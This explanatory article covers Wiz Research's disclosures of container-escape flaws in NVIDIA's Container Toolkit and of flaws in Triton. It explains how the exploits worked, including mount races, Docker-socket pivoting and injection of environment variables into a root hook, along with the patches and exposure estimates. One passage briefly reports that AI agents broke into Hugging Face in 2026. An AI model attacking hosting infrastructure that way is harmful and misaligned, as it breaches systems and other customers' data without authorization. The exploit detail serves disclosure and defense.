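# Wiz Research's vulnerability disclosures in NVIDIA's AI infrastructure software

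## NVIDIA's GPU container software and why Wiz examined it

Between September 2024 and August 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed three sets of serious flaws in NVIDIA's software for running AI on its graphics processors (GPUs). The first two were in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the open-source software that gives containers access to a machine's GPUs. Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132 in September 2024 and CVE-2025-23266, which it named NVIDIAScape, on July 17, 2025. Each let a malicious container take over the machine it ran on. The third, published on August 4, 2025, was a chain of three flaws in the Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's open-source program for running trained models and answering requests to them. NVIDIA has patched all of these flaws.

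Labels that begin with CVE identify entries in a public catalog of vulnerabilities by year and serial number. Most entries also carry a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The Stack, a technology news site, reported a score of 9.0 for the 2024 flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266*, from the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same score for NVIDIAScape. Both count as critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) rates the best known of the Triton flaws 8.1, which is only "high", although Wiz calls the chain critical. The two labels don't necessarily conflict, because a CVSS score rates a single flaw on its own. The score also leaves out how many machines run the software, which matters a good deal for a tool as common as the Container Toolkit.

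### What a container isolates

A container is a packaged program that runs separately from the other programs on a machine (the host) but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. The US standards agency NIST (2017) describes containers as operating system virtualization combined with software packaging. The packaging is the container image, the bundle of files and settings from which a container starts. Whoever builds the image decides what it contains. The kernel provides the virtualization by giving each container its own view of files, processes and network, and it limits the memory and processor time the container can use.

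The container has no kernel of its own, though. To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, and in an ordinary container that call goes directly to the host's kernel, as Google Cloud pointed out when it introduced gVisor, its sandbox for containers. Administrators can filter the calls, but the same kernel does the filtering. gVisor's security documentation therefore describes such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise". A bug in the kernel, or in a privileged program that handles the container from outside, may be enough for a container escape, in which code in a container gains access to the host.

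A virtual machine runs its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates that kernel from the host. An attacker who compromises the kernel is still inside the virtual machine. gVisor's developers call this the gold standard of isolation, but it has high overhead because each virtual machine needs resources reserved in advance and must boot a full Linux kernel.

gVisor is an attempt to get much of the same protection for less. It puts a second kernel, which its developers wrote from scratch in the programming language Go, between the container and the host, and runs that kernel as an ordinary program. A system call from the container stops there. The gVisor kernel does the work itself and makes only a restricted set of calls to the host, so an attacker would have to defeat two kernels that have no code in common. In exchange, as gVisor's introduction concedes, some applications do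 not run and every system call costs more.

This arrangement provides weaker isolation when the workload uses a GPU. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the design proposal, has the sandbox pass GPU calls to the host's NVIDIA driver. Its stated goals exclude isolating GPU workloads from each other beyond what the driver and hardware already provide. The sandbox also does not replace NVIDIA's helper software. A gVisor guide (2023) to running an image generator in the sandbox has the user install the Container Toolkit on the host.

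### How a GPU container starts

Giving a container access to a simple device used to mean making one device file visible inside it. According to CNCF, a foundation for cloud software, more complex devices need several device files, other files from the host, and perhaps a check that the container can run on the device. The Container Toolkit handles this for NVIDIA's GPUs while the container is starting. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* and Wiz's technical account of CVE-2024-0132 describe the same sequence, which on a machine with Docker goes as follows.

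1. A user asks Docker to run an image. Docker turns the request into a configuration and hands it to containerd, a service that fetches images and manages containers through their lives. (Kubernetes, the system that runs containers across a cluster of machines, uses containerd or an alternative such as CRI-O.)
2. Normally runc, the low-level runtime, would now create the container. With the Toolkit in place, NVIDIA's own runtime steps in first. It is a thin wrapper that adds one instruction to the configuration, telling runc to run an NVIDIA program at a set point, and then calls runc. A program that runs at a set point in a container's life is a hook.
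3. runc creates the container but does not yet start the program inside it. It runs NVIDIA's hook.
4. The hook reads the configuration, works out which GPUs the container should get and calls a command-line tool. That tool mounts device files, driver libraries and utilities into the container, which means that it makes them appear at a location there without copying them.
5. The hook finishes. runc carries on with the setup, applies the security restrictions and starts the container's own program.

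The danger arises while runc waits for the hook. The hook runs on the host with the host's privileges, and the restrictions on a running container do not apply yet. It handles files from the image, and whoever built the image chose their names and arrangement. Privileged programs often handle untrusted files, usually without trouble. But if the hook makes a mistake about where a path leads, it could affect the host's own files, while the same mistake inside a finished container would harm only that container.

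Wiz found that the Toolkit mounted files from the host into the container and also from one place in the container to another, to keep GPU programs and drivers compatible. Mounts within the container make mistakes easier because a program on the host has to follow paths that the image's author laid out and make sure that neither end leads outside the container. CVE-2024-0132 was a failure of that check. NVIDIAScape was exploitable through the image's settings, which reached a different NVIDIA hook. In both cases, isolation failed before the container's own program started.

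This also explains why gVisor protected less than its design suggests. According to its documentation, it does not help against attacks on components that act before the sandbox takes effect. Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 could bring host files into a gVisor sandbox, although the last step from reading those files to controlling the host needed adjusting on some Linux distributions.

NVIDIA has since replaced this sequence as its default with the Container Device Interface (CDI). In this open standard, a file on the host describes the changes a container needs in order to use a device, and the container runtime makes them. NVIDIA's *Support for Container Device Interface* explains that in CDI mode the company's runtime does not insert its old hook, so the code at fault in CVE-2024-0132 never runs. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, CDI became the runtime's default with version 1.18.0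 of the Toolkit, and the older "legacy" mode is deprecated but still available. But a CDI file can still list hooks of its own, and Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* includes some CDI installations among those at risk from the second escape.

### The GPU Operator and Triton

NVIDIA considers setting up GPU machines by hand difficult and error-prone. Its GPU Operator automates the job on Kubernetes clusters by installing and managing the drivers, the Container Toolkit, the plugin through which Kubernetes assigns GPUs to workloads, and monitoring tools. This also spreads any flaw in the Toolkit across a cluster's GPU machines. Many AI platforms and ready-made virtual machine images also include the Toolkit, so some organizations probably run it without having chosen it. The Operator has also moved to CDI, which has been the default since version 25.10.0, according to NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface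 (CDI) Support in the GPU Operator*.

Triton uses trained models to answer requests from users or other programs, and is not involved in starting containers. It can manage many models at once, on GPUs or ordinary processors, and TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* describes its basic job as routing each request to the right model. The models may come from different frameworks, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, so Triton has a separate component, or backend, for running each kind. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* concentrates on the Python backend, partly because several other backends depend on it. A model set up under another backend may therefore still use the Python one.

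An attacker therefore has to get a malicious image onto the host to exploit the Toolkit, but might only need to send requests to the server to exploit Triton.

### Wiz's route to NVIDIA's software

Wiz Research is the research team of Wiz, a New York company that sells a platform for finding security problems in cloud systems. Its write-ups of all three sets of flaws tell customers how to find affected machines with Wiz's product. NVIDIA acknowledged and fixed the flaws, but Wiz's statements about how widespread or urgent they were deserve more caution because Wiz sells a product for dealing with them.

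Google now owns Wiz, but it did not when Wiz made these disclosures. Google (2025) announced an agreement to buy the company for $32 billion on March 18, 2025, and Google (2026) announced the completion of the purchase on March 11, 2026. Antitrust reviews ended in November 2025 in the United States and in February 2026 in the European Union, according to SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026). The Hacker News (2025) called Wiz "Google-owned" in its July report on NVIDIAScape, about eight months before the purchase was complete.

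The Wiz team came to NVIDIA's container tools while investigating services that host AI models for customers, including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. According to Wiz's first disclosure, these services tended to run customers' models as containers on shared machines, with several customers using the same GPU. The researchers wondered whether one customer could read another's models, prompts or data through the GPU itself, so they began examining NVIDIA's kernel modules, development kit and runtime tools. They then came across the Container Toolkit, saw that it offered many openings for a container escape, and put the GPU question aside.

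In a multi-tenant service, where several customers' workloads share machines or a cluster, an attacker can run a malicious image just by signing up as a customer. Elsewhere, the attacker has to get the image to the victim, for example by persuading a developer to download it or by tampering with a store of images that the victim trusts. Nearly everyone also used the Toolkit. In their 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho called GPUs "the one common factor between all AI providers" and described the Toolkit flaw as a dream vulnerability, one that affected the whole cloud ecosystem at once. The Triton research fits the same program, which by then covered every layer of the software that AI runs on.

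Wiz concluded in September 2024 that "the real and immediate security risk for AI applications today" comes from infrastructure and tooling, and that the hype about AI security tends to focus on futuristic, AI-based attacks. It repeated the argument almost word for word in July 2025, and Ben-Sasson and Riancho shortened it to "AI security is infrastructure security".

The disclosures are good evidence that conventional flaws in AI infrastructure are serious and within an attacker's reach, but they don't show whether attacks by AI are a remote threat by comparison, because a search for vulnerabilities in container software can't test that. It was easy to believe in 2024 that such attacks were remote. The Stack's report on the first disclosure noted that OpenAI's latest model could pass 0% of college-level hacking exercises.

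Less than two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the hosting services Wiz had studied. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 700 agents had taken part. The attack was AI-driven and also targeted AI infrastructure, so it is hard to place on either side of Wiz's contrast.

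## CVE-2024-0132: the first container escape and its incomplete patch

CVE-2024-0132 came from a compatibility feature in the Container Toolkit. A program written for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, may not run on a machine with an older driver. Image builders can get around this by including CUDA compatibility libraries in the image. These libraries sit in a separate directory that most programs don't search, so while preparing a container, the toolkit searched that directory and mounted the libraries it found into the container's ordinary library directory.

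Both directories belong to the container, so the mounts should not involve the host's files. But the Toolkit does the mounting from the host, so a path that climbs out of the container's file system leads to the host's files. Wiz focused on these mounts because it suspected that whoever built the image could control their source.

### How the escape worked

The obvious attack is to replace a library with a symbolic link (a small file that redirects to another location) pointing to the host. Ben-Sasson and Riancho reported in their Black Hat talk that this failed. Before mounting anything, the Toolkit followed every link to its end and made sure that the resulting path stayed inside the container.

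However, the Toolkit checked all the paths at the start and then mounted them one by one without checking again. Each mount changes the file system, and mounting one directory over another makes the second show the contents of the first. Wiz built an image whose first mount did this to the directory that held the remaining libraries. The next path on the list had passed the check as an ordinary file, but when the Toolkit mounted it, the path led to a symbolic link pointing out of the container. The kernel followed the link, and the host's entire file system appeared inside the container.

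This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something changes between the check and the use, so the check no longer holds. Exploiting such flaws often takes luck because the attacker has to make the change within a very short interval. Here the Toolkit made the change itself during normal operation, so a single image with the right contents was enough. It also helped the attacker that the Toolkit accepted directories where it expected library files and filtered the candidates by little more than the version numbers in their names.

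An administrator didn't have to make a mistake to be exposed, since INCIBE's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024) lists the Toolkit's default configuration as vulnerable.

### From reading files to controlling the host

The host's files appeared in the container as read-only, so an attacker could read passwords, keys and other customers' data but could not alter a program or add a user account. Wiz got around this limit with Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to exchange messages. A socket has a path in the file system, like a file, but sending a message through it doesn't change any file, so Linux allows it even on a read-only mount.

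Docker accepts instructions through a socket. Wiz's container used the host's Docker socket to start a second, privileged container with full read and write access to the host's file system. From there the researchers could also monitor network traffic and debug running processes. Wiz said containerd's socket could be used the same way.

Docker was working as designed. In *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* (April 2025), the security company Trend Micro reports that Docker's security team treats the Docker socket as a privileged interface and considers anyone who can use it to effectively have full administrative control of the host. The usual protection is to keep containers from reaching the socket, but the escape removed that protection.

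### Why CDI was safe and gVisor was not

Machines that used CDI were safe because CDI does not use the faulty code. Podman, an alternative to Docker, supports CDI natively. Red Hat, which sells enterprise Linux software, also uses CDI for its containers that include the Toolkit. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23359* gives this as one reason the later bypass of NVIDIA's patch did not affect its products. But CDI was not yet the Toolkit's default in 2024, so most of the people it protected had chosen it for other reasons.

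gVisor, which Wiz called the de facto standard for container isolation, did not stop the attack. The confirmed result is that code in the sandbox could read the host's files. The second stage, which used the Docker socket, needed changes on some Linux distributions, and Wiz did not describe a complete takeover of a machine running gVisor.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho nevertheless recommended gVisor in August 2025, alongside barriers based on virtual machines. Their advice is reasonable because a flaw in a helper program outside the sandbox doesn't weaken gVisor's protection against bugs in the host's kernel.

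Red Hat rated the bypass "important" instead of "critical" because an attack requires someone to run an image crafted by the attacker, which Red Hat considers untypical. That may be true for a company that runs only signed images from a trusted supplier, but AI hosting services run images from strangers as a normal part of their business.

### What Wiz reached at Replicate and DigitalOcean

Wiz tried the exploit on commercial services, posing as an ordinary customer. *Breaking Out of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) states that they tested all major AI platforms and that every one was susceptible. It does not list the platforms, which makes the claim hard to check, but it describes two cases in detail.

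Replicate's customers package their models in a container format called Cog. The researchers uploaded a malicious Cog container and escaped from it to the machine in Replicate's cluster that ran it. In the machine's files, they found a password for a central Redis database, which Replicate used as a task queue to pass users' prompts to models and return the outputs. The queue served both public and private models, so an attacker with the password could have read customers' prompts and outputs or interfered with them.

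At Paperspace, DigitalOcean's GPU service, the same exploit again gave the researchers access to the node's files. These included Kubernetes credentials that let them list all 727 nodes in the cluster and retrieve stored secrets. The example in the slides, a secret for a container image registry, belongs to a test container under Riancho's own name. An attacker with such credentials could have reached customers' secrets, source code and models.

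These were tests by researchers, and Wiz worked with the security teams of NVIDIA, Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix the problems. Wiz later wrote that such escapes had "allowed access to sensitive customer data" at both services. The researchers could reach this data, but the statement doesn't establish how much of it they opened.

In both cases, the researchers read files and found credentials that provided a path to other customers' data. They did not need the Docker socket. A read-only mount is therefore weaker protection than it might seem, and the gVisor result looks more serious, since reading the host's files was the part that worked.

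Wiz had reached a Redis queue at Replicate once before, by a different route, and reported that problem to the company in January 2024, months before it reported the NVIDIA flaw. According to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*, the researchers could not easily escape from their container that time, but it shared a network connection with a neighboring container that had already logged in to the queue. They had no password, so they inserted their own commands into the neighbor's open session. To avoid touching other people's data, they planned the demonstration around a request from a second account of their own, and showed that they could read a prompt and change the model's answer.

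Replicate fixed that problem quickly, but when the researchers came back with the NVIDIA exploit, the node still had a password to a central queue holding many customers' requests. The first fix had apparently closed one way in and left the queue shared. Separate queues, or credentials limited to one customer's requests, would have reduced the damage from either attack.

Microsoft's Azure was a third test case. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), the abstract for another talk, reports that the effects at Azure, DigitalOcean and Replicate varied widely. One test had a minor impact. In another, the researchers' movement through the provider's systems alerted its defenders. The third ended in a complete takeover of the service, which fits what they found at Paperspace. SecTor's summary of a later version of the talk, also titled *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*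 (2025), attributes the differences to the services' design and security practices, since the flaw was the same everywhere. Three providers are a small sample, but the two detailed cases support this explanation, because the damage depended on which credentials the provider had left on the node and what they gave access to.

### The first patch and the bypass

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on September 1, 2024. NVIDIA acknowledged the report two days later and released a patch on September 26, in version 1.16.2 of the Toolkit and version 24.6.2 of the GPU Operator. By October 1, Amazon Web Services had prepared updated machine images for its container service, but its *Issue with NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2024-0133)* (2024) left it to customers to switch to them. On October 3, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit*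 (2024) urged users to update immediately.

Wiz published only an outline of the attack in September, to give organizations time to patch. It then withheld the details for several more months because NVIDIA's product security team had found that the patch was incomplete.

According to NVIDIA, the Toolkit began skipping directories and symbolic links when mounting libraries in version 1.16.2. Wiz's image had relied on both, with a directory in place of a library and a symbolic link to the host. But the Toolkit still checked each file before mounting it, and nothing kept the file from changing in between. The Zero Day Initiative (2025), Trend Micro's program for reporting flaws to vendors, attributed the remaining flaw to a lack of proper locking in the function that performs the mounts.

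An attacker now needed another way to make the change at the right moment. Yupeng's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), a notice on a public security mailing list, explained that shared volumes and a race condition could defeat the first patch. A volume is storage that containers can share, so one container can alter files there while the Toolkit is preparing another. Trend Micro outlined such an attack using two linked images. It was harder than the original because timing now mattered. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025), the official record of the bypass, lists a high attack complexity and a CVSS score of 8.3. As before, the host's files appeared in the container, and the attacker could go on to the sockets.

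Several people found the bypass or helped to close it. Wiz credited NVIDIA's own team with finding it and worked with that team on the second patch. The Zero Day Initiative credited Dre Cura of Trend Micro, whose report reached NVIDIA on February 11, 2025. On February 14, Yupeng, writing from a Huawei address, named Lei Wang, who also had a Huawei address, as the finder. Trend Micro found the problem while reviewing NVIDIA's patches, and Yupeng's notice also describes it as a way around the first patch. Attackers can also use a published patch to see where to look, so a skilled one could probably have found the same gap.

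NVIDIA had fixed it by the time these reports appeared. NVIDIA's *Releases* dates version 1.17.4 of the Toolkit to January 23, 2025. The company disclosed CVE-2025-23359 on February 11, US time, and said that all Toolkit versions up to 1.17.3 and all GPU Operator versions up to 24.9.1 were vulnerable. Version 24.9.2 fixed the Operator.

Organizations that had patched promptly in September were thus open to the bypass for about four months before a fix existed. For nearly three weeks after that, the fix was public but the flaw had no public description. Releasing the fix first lets customers update before attackers know what to look for. But customers may also see no reason to hurry, and because the Toolkit is open source, anyone could study what NVIDIA had changed. Fixes also took time to reach users of other companies' products. AWS's *ALASNVIDIA-2025-002* (2025), which announced version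 1.17.4 to Amazon Linux users, is dated March 6.

These sources contain no evidence that criminals used either flaw. In April 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its assessment to the bypass's record, listing exploitation as at the proof-of-concept stage.

### What the second patch cost users

NVIDIA's second patch disabled the feature by default instead of adding another check. Since version 1.17.4, the Toolkit no longer mounts an image's compatibility libraries into the ordinary library directory by default, so an attacker has no such mount to redirect. This was safer than trying to anticipate every way of misusing the mount. Between the two patches, version 1.17.0 had fixed a related flaw, CVE-2024-0134, in which symbolic links created as a container started could lead outside it. After these flaws, NVIDIA had good reason to distrust paths supplied by an image.

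Some users lost a feature they needed. The compatibility libraries are still in the image, but programs that look for them in the usual place no longer find them and may fail on machines with older drivers. NVIDIA suggested explicitly configuring these programs to look in the original directory. But if the same container runs on machines with different drivers, a program may then load the image's libraries even where the host's driver is newer. The mismatch can cause errors and makes the container less portable.

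NVIDIA also included an optional setting, `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container`, that restores the old behavior and, as the company warned in the official record, the vulnerability. If an administrator turns it on to repair a broken application, the patched Toolkit is open to attack again, and a scan that only compares version numbers would miss this.

In its April report, Trend Micro advised organizations to leave this setting off unless they needed it. The "incomplete" patch in the report's title was the one from September 2024, though the title could suggest that NVIDIA still had no fix. Trend Micro found version 1.17.4 vulnerable only with the setting turned on. The Hacker News confirmed that the flaw was CVE-2025-23359, which Wiz had described in February.

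The report added a separate problem that affects Docker on Linux and cannot be used to escape from a container. When Docker creates containers with several mounts of a certain shared type, some entries remain in the system's mount list after the containers stop. The list can grow until Docker cannot start new containers and administrators cannot log in remotely. Trend Micro noted that NVIDIA and developers of Docker's open-source base had independently reported the same problem, and that it was unclear whether Docker or the Linux kernel was at fault.

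NVIDIA later added a setting in version 1.17.7 of the Toolkit for how containers use the compatibility libraries. The new default method made the feature work again in some of the cases where it had failed.

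## CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape): the second container escape and how many clouds were exposed

To close the first escape, NVIDIA switched off the Container Toolkit's support for CUDA compatibility libraries. In its release notes for version 1.17.5, NVIDIA announced that it had restored this support, "removed by default in v1.17.4", through a dedicated hook called `enable-cuda-compat`. Wiz identifies that hook as the source of NVIDIAScape.

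### How an image's settings reached a privileged program

A Linux program starts with a set of environment variables, which are named settings it normally inherits from the program that launched it. They hold information such as the user's language or the directories to search for commands. Anyone who builds a container image can set variables for the software inside it, and most builders routinely do.

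Most programs rely on shared libraries, files of ready-made code that a component called the dynamic linker loads as the program starts. One variable makes the linker load an extra library before the others, which helps with debugging. But anyone who can set this variable for a program can run their own code inside it, with all of the program's privileges.

Loading extra code this way does little harm inside a container, because the code is confined there. But NVIDIA's hook ran on the host with full administrative (root) privileges. The blogger kidbomb, in *NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, reproduced the attack and traced how the image's variables reached the hook. Docker copies them into the new container's configuration. NVIDIA's runtime then added its hook to the same configuration without specifying any variables for it, so the hook inherited the image's. The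 hook also worked from the container's file system, so the library could come from the image. The linker loaded it, giving the attacker's code control of the host before the container's own program had started.

To guard against this, the Linux linker ignores risky variables when a program needs "secure execution". But root privileges alone don't trigger this safeguard. When kidbomb ran an ordinary command as an administrator with the variable set, the linker still loaded the test library.

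The first escape was much more elaborate, and it gave only read access to the host's files until the attacker used a socket. NVIDIAScape gave root access at once, and Wiz's demonstration was a library and a three-line Dockerfile. The difference may matter little to a skilled attacker, since the first exploit also worked reliably once built. It matters more for less skilled attackers, because Wiz published the full exploit two days after NVIDIA's bulletin, whereas in 2024 it had withheld the details for months.

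CDI mode had protected machines from the first escape, but it didn't protect them from this one. NVIDIA's bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces in full, lists all Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as vulnerable, but those before 1.17.5 only in CDI mode. On those earlier versions, an administrator who had switched to CDI because of the first flaw could therefore have been exposed to the second, while one still using the older legacy mode was safe.

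The older versions also complicate Wiz's account of the cause, because they did not yet have the `enable-cuda-compat` hook. At least one other hook must have had the same weakness. NVIDIA's bulletin refers to "some hooks", and kidbomb found that the patch changed two of them. NVIDIA probably extended an existing weakness in CDI mode to legacy mode when it brought back the compatibility feature.

Even in legacy mode, some machines listed as vulnerable may have been safe in practice. On version 1.17.7, kidbomb had to change a setting before the compatibility hook would run. That fits NVIDIA's statement in its release notes that 1.17.7 introduced a new default method for handling the libraries.

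### Disclosure at Pwn2Own and the fix

Wiz revealed the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which the Zero Day Initiative pays researchers for working exploits and passes the flaws on to vendors. On May 17, 2025, the last day, Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz exploited the Toolkit to escape a container and won $30,000 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). NVIDIA published its bulletin on July 15, with fixes in version 1.17.8 of the Toolkit and 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator.

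Administrators who could not update immediately could disable the compatibility hook. Those with an older Operator could also keep that version and have it install the patched Toolkit. CDI users on Toolkit versions before 1.17.5 didn't have the hook, so disabling it would presumably have had no effect, and updating was the safer choice.

The fix was small. According to kidbomb, the patched runtime gives each hook an explicit list of variables instead of letting it inherit them from the image. The list has one entry, a switch for debugging messages. NVIDIA's release notes describe 1.17.8 as a bugfix release and mention the new switch but not the flaw, so someone who read only the notes would have had no reason to update quickly.

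The same bulletin covered CVE-2025-23267, a less severe flaw in another hook. A crafted image could exploit it to tamper with data or crash a system. NVIDIA credited Lei Wang and Min Yao of Huawei Cloud. Wang had also found the bypass of NVIDIA's first patch, according to Yupeng's February notice.

The published accounts of NVIDIAScape disagree on three details:

- Severity: NVIDIA's score is 9.0, while the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) has 8.8. The two ratings differ in one component. NVIDIA assumed an attacker on a neighboring network, and the Zero Day Initiative assumed one who can already run code on the machine.
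- Report date: Wiz dates its report to NVIDIA to the contest on May 17, and the Zero Day Initiative gives June 5. The first may be the handover at the contest and the second a formal filing, but neither organization explains the gap. NVIDIA took 59 days to publish its bulletin by Wiz's count and 40 by the other.
- Last vulnerable Operator: NVIDIA names version 25.3.0 and Wiz names 25.3.1. Wiz's version is almost certainly a slip, because 25.3.1 is the release with the fix, and Wiz's own instructions elsewhere treat only earlier versions as needing the patched Toolkit.

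### What the 35% and 37% figures count

Wiz estimated the exposure for both container escapes. The headline of its first disclosure, in September 2024, said that the flaw affected "over 35% of cloud environments", while a Trend Micro article on the same flaw gave the researchers' estimate as 33%. For NVIDIAScape, SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw* reports that Wiz analyzed more than 100,000 public cloud environments and predicted that about 37% "could be vulnerable". The Hacker News omitted the "could" and wrote that the flaw "affects 37% of cloud environments".

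An environment here is presumably one organization's setup with a cloud provider. If so, a company with one GPU machine counts as much as a hosting service with hundreds, and the percentage doesn't measure the share of machines, workloads or data at risk. It is also unclear how Wiz chose its sample. If it scanned its own customers, the sample overrepresents organizations large enough to buy cloud security software.

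Both figures most likely measure how common the Toolkit is, since they are nearly the same even though CDI users were safe from the first flaw but not the second. A machine with every update available in early July 2025 still ran a version that NVIDIA lists as vulnerable, so the rise from 35% to 37% does not mean that organizations neglected to patch.

A cloud customer can easily have the Toolkit without ever running a stranger's container image. AWS's *Release Notes Archive* shows that Amazon includes the Toolkit in its machine images for deep learning. A customer who starts one of these machines and runs only containers built in-house would presumably count toward Wiz's percentage, but is much harder to attack than a service that anyone can join.

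Wiz said in 2024 that the urgency of patching depended on how an environment was built and how far its owner trusted the images it ran. Someone who downloads a malicious image onto a workstation may lose control of that workstation. On a shared Kubernetes cluster, the attacker may reach other applications' data and secrets on the same node or even across the cluster. For both flaws, Wiz recommended patching first wherever untrusted images were likely to run, and checking whether the Toolkit was in use. It also told customers to ignore internet exposure, the usual basis for ranking vulnerable servers, because the attack arrives inside the image.

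Red Hat and EGI, a federation of European computing centers for research, rated CVE-2025-23359, the bypass of NVIDIA's first patch, differently, which shows how much the severity depends on who supplies the images. Red Hat chose the lower rating with signed images in mind. In *Address vulnerabilities in nvidia-toolkit and nvidia-gpu-operator* (2025), EGI raised the rating from high to critical because of what a container escape could do to its infrastructure. It ordered all sites to patch, apply a workaround or remove the software by March 6, 2025, and threatened to suspend those that did not respond. Both judgments seem reasonable, because EGI, unlike Red Hat, was responsible for shared computing sites.

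The number of services that run customers' own images on shared GPU machines would better measure the risk of one customer attacking another, but Wiz has not published it. There are surely far fewer such services than 37% of cloud environments, but each may hold the data of thousands of customers, as the tests at Replicate and DigitalOcean suggested. The 37% figure therefore overstates how many organizations an outsider could easily attack, and it doesn't measure how much damage one successful attack could do.

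### How cloud providers responded

AWS has the fullest public record. Its October 2024 bulletin on the first escape covered its container service, its Kubernetes service EKS, and Bottlerocket, an operating system for running containers. For NVIDIAScape, AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2025-125* (2025) brought the fix to Amazon Linux 2023 users. The related entry, AWS's *CVE-2025-23267* (2025), dates that update to July 17, two days after NVIDIA's bulletin and the same day as Wiz's post.

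Huawei Cloud also warned its customers about both escapes. Its *Notice of the NVIDIA Container Toolkit Container Escape Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists the versions of the company's Kubernetes GPU add-on that could contain the flaws, explains how to check a node, and advises against running untrusted images until the fix is in place.

There is much less public evidence of how Microsoft and Google Cloud responded. Neither company seems to have published a customer bulletin like Amazon's, but Vulners' *AZL-65648*, an entry in a vulnerability database, indicates that Microsoft fixed the package in Azure Linux, its own Linux distribution. Both companies may still have patched quickly, because a provider can update the machines behind a fully managed service without telling customers, who can't check for themselves. Most of the public notices concern machines that customers have to update themselves,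 so they contain little information about the shared services where the flaw was most dangerous.

### Evidence of real attacks

There are no public reports of criminals using either escape. When NVIDIA patched the first one, heise online's *Malicious code loophole in Nvidia Container Toolkit closed* found no reports of attacks. On July 18, 2025, the US agency CISA added an assessment to MITRE's official record for NVIDIAScape, rating exploitation as "none" and the technical impact of a successful attack as "total".

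CISA made that assessment one day after Wiz published working exploit code, so it doesn't cover later attacks. The lack of reported attacks is also weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a flaw in a public web server, because this attack happens on a provider's machine while a container is starting. Other customers could hardly notice it, and the provider may choose not to disclose it. Still, the code has been public since July 2025, and widespread abuse would probably have been reported by now.

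Attackers used a different route to break into a GPU cloud run by the South Korean provider NHN Cloud. On December 6, 2026, the company disclosed the intrusion at its Gwangju data center, which houses the country's National AI Data Center. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) summarizes what the company has confirmed. On November 29, an attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to get into a container. Investigators later found malicious code on some hypervisors, and found that customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with an outside system. NHN Cloud has not named the flaw, explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors, or linked the breach to the Container Toolkit. As of December 7, nobody had confirmed a leak of personal data.

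The breach is therefore not evidence that criminals have used Wiz's findings. But it makes the general scenario harder to dismiss as a research exercise, because someone attacked a shared GPU service through NVIDIA's software and the attack affected customers' machines.

### New flaws in the Toolkit in 2026

Researchers exploited the Toolkit twice more at the next Pwn2Own Berlin, according to Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*. On May 14, 2026, Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, known as chompie, won $50,000 for an exploit that used a single bug. A team from Interrupt Labs tried the same day but ran out of time. On May 15, 0xDACA and Noam Trobishi won $25,000 with a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it.

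The Zero Day Initiative withheld the details to give NVIDIA time to fix the vulnerability. In Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), an employee who took part in some of the disclosures noted that a real attacker would need to already have some access to the container environment. This is a real obstacle for someone attacking a company that runs its own images, but customers of a GPU hosting service have that access by design.

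On July 1, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the Toolkit. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* rates the flaw 8.5 and lists versions through 1.19.0 as affected, with a fix in 1.19.1. Amazon Linux users received a fix on July 20, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). OffSeq had found no reports of exploitation by mid-November, according to its threat-tracking page, *CVE-2026-24260*.

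No published source connects this vulnerability to the contest, though given the timing, it may have been one of the bugs used there. The second winning exploit used a different kind of bug, and the organizers did not say what kind chompie used.

CVE-2024-0132 and its bypass also depended on a change between a check and a use, so NVIDIA has now fixed this type of mistake in the Toolkit at least three times. Version 1.19.0 was vulnerable even though CDI had been the default since 1.18.0. It isn't clear from the public descriptions whether the new flaw works in CDI mode, but after NVIDIAScape it would be unwise to assume CDI is safe.

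### Virtual machines as a second barrier

After both escapes, Wiz argued that containers are not a strong security barrier, so designers of shared services should "assume a vulnerability" and put at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, between customers. Ben-Sasson and Riancho gave similar advice at Black Hat. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes through the Toolkit reaches only that virtual machine's kernel and finds no other customer's data there.

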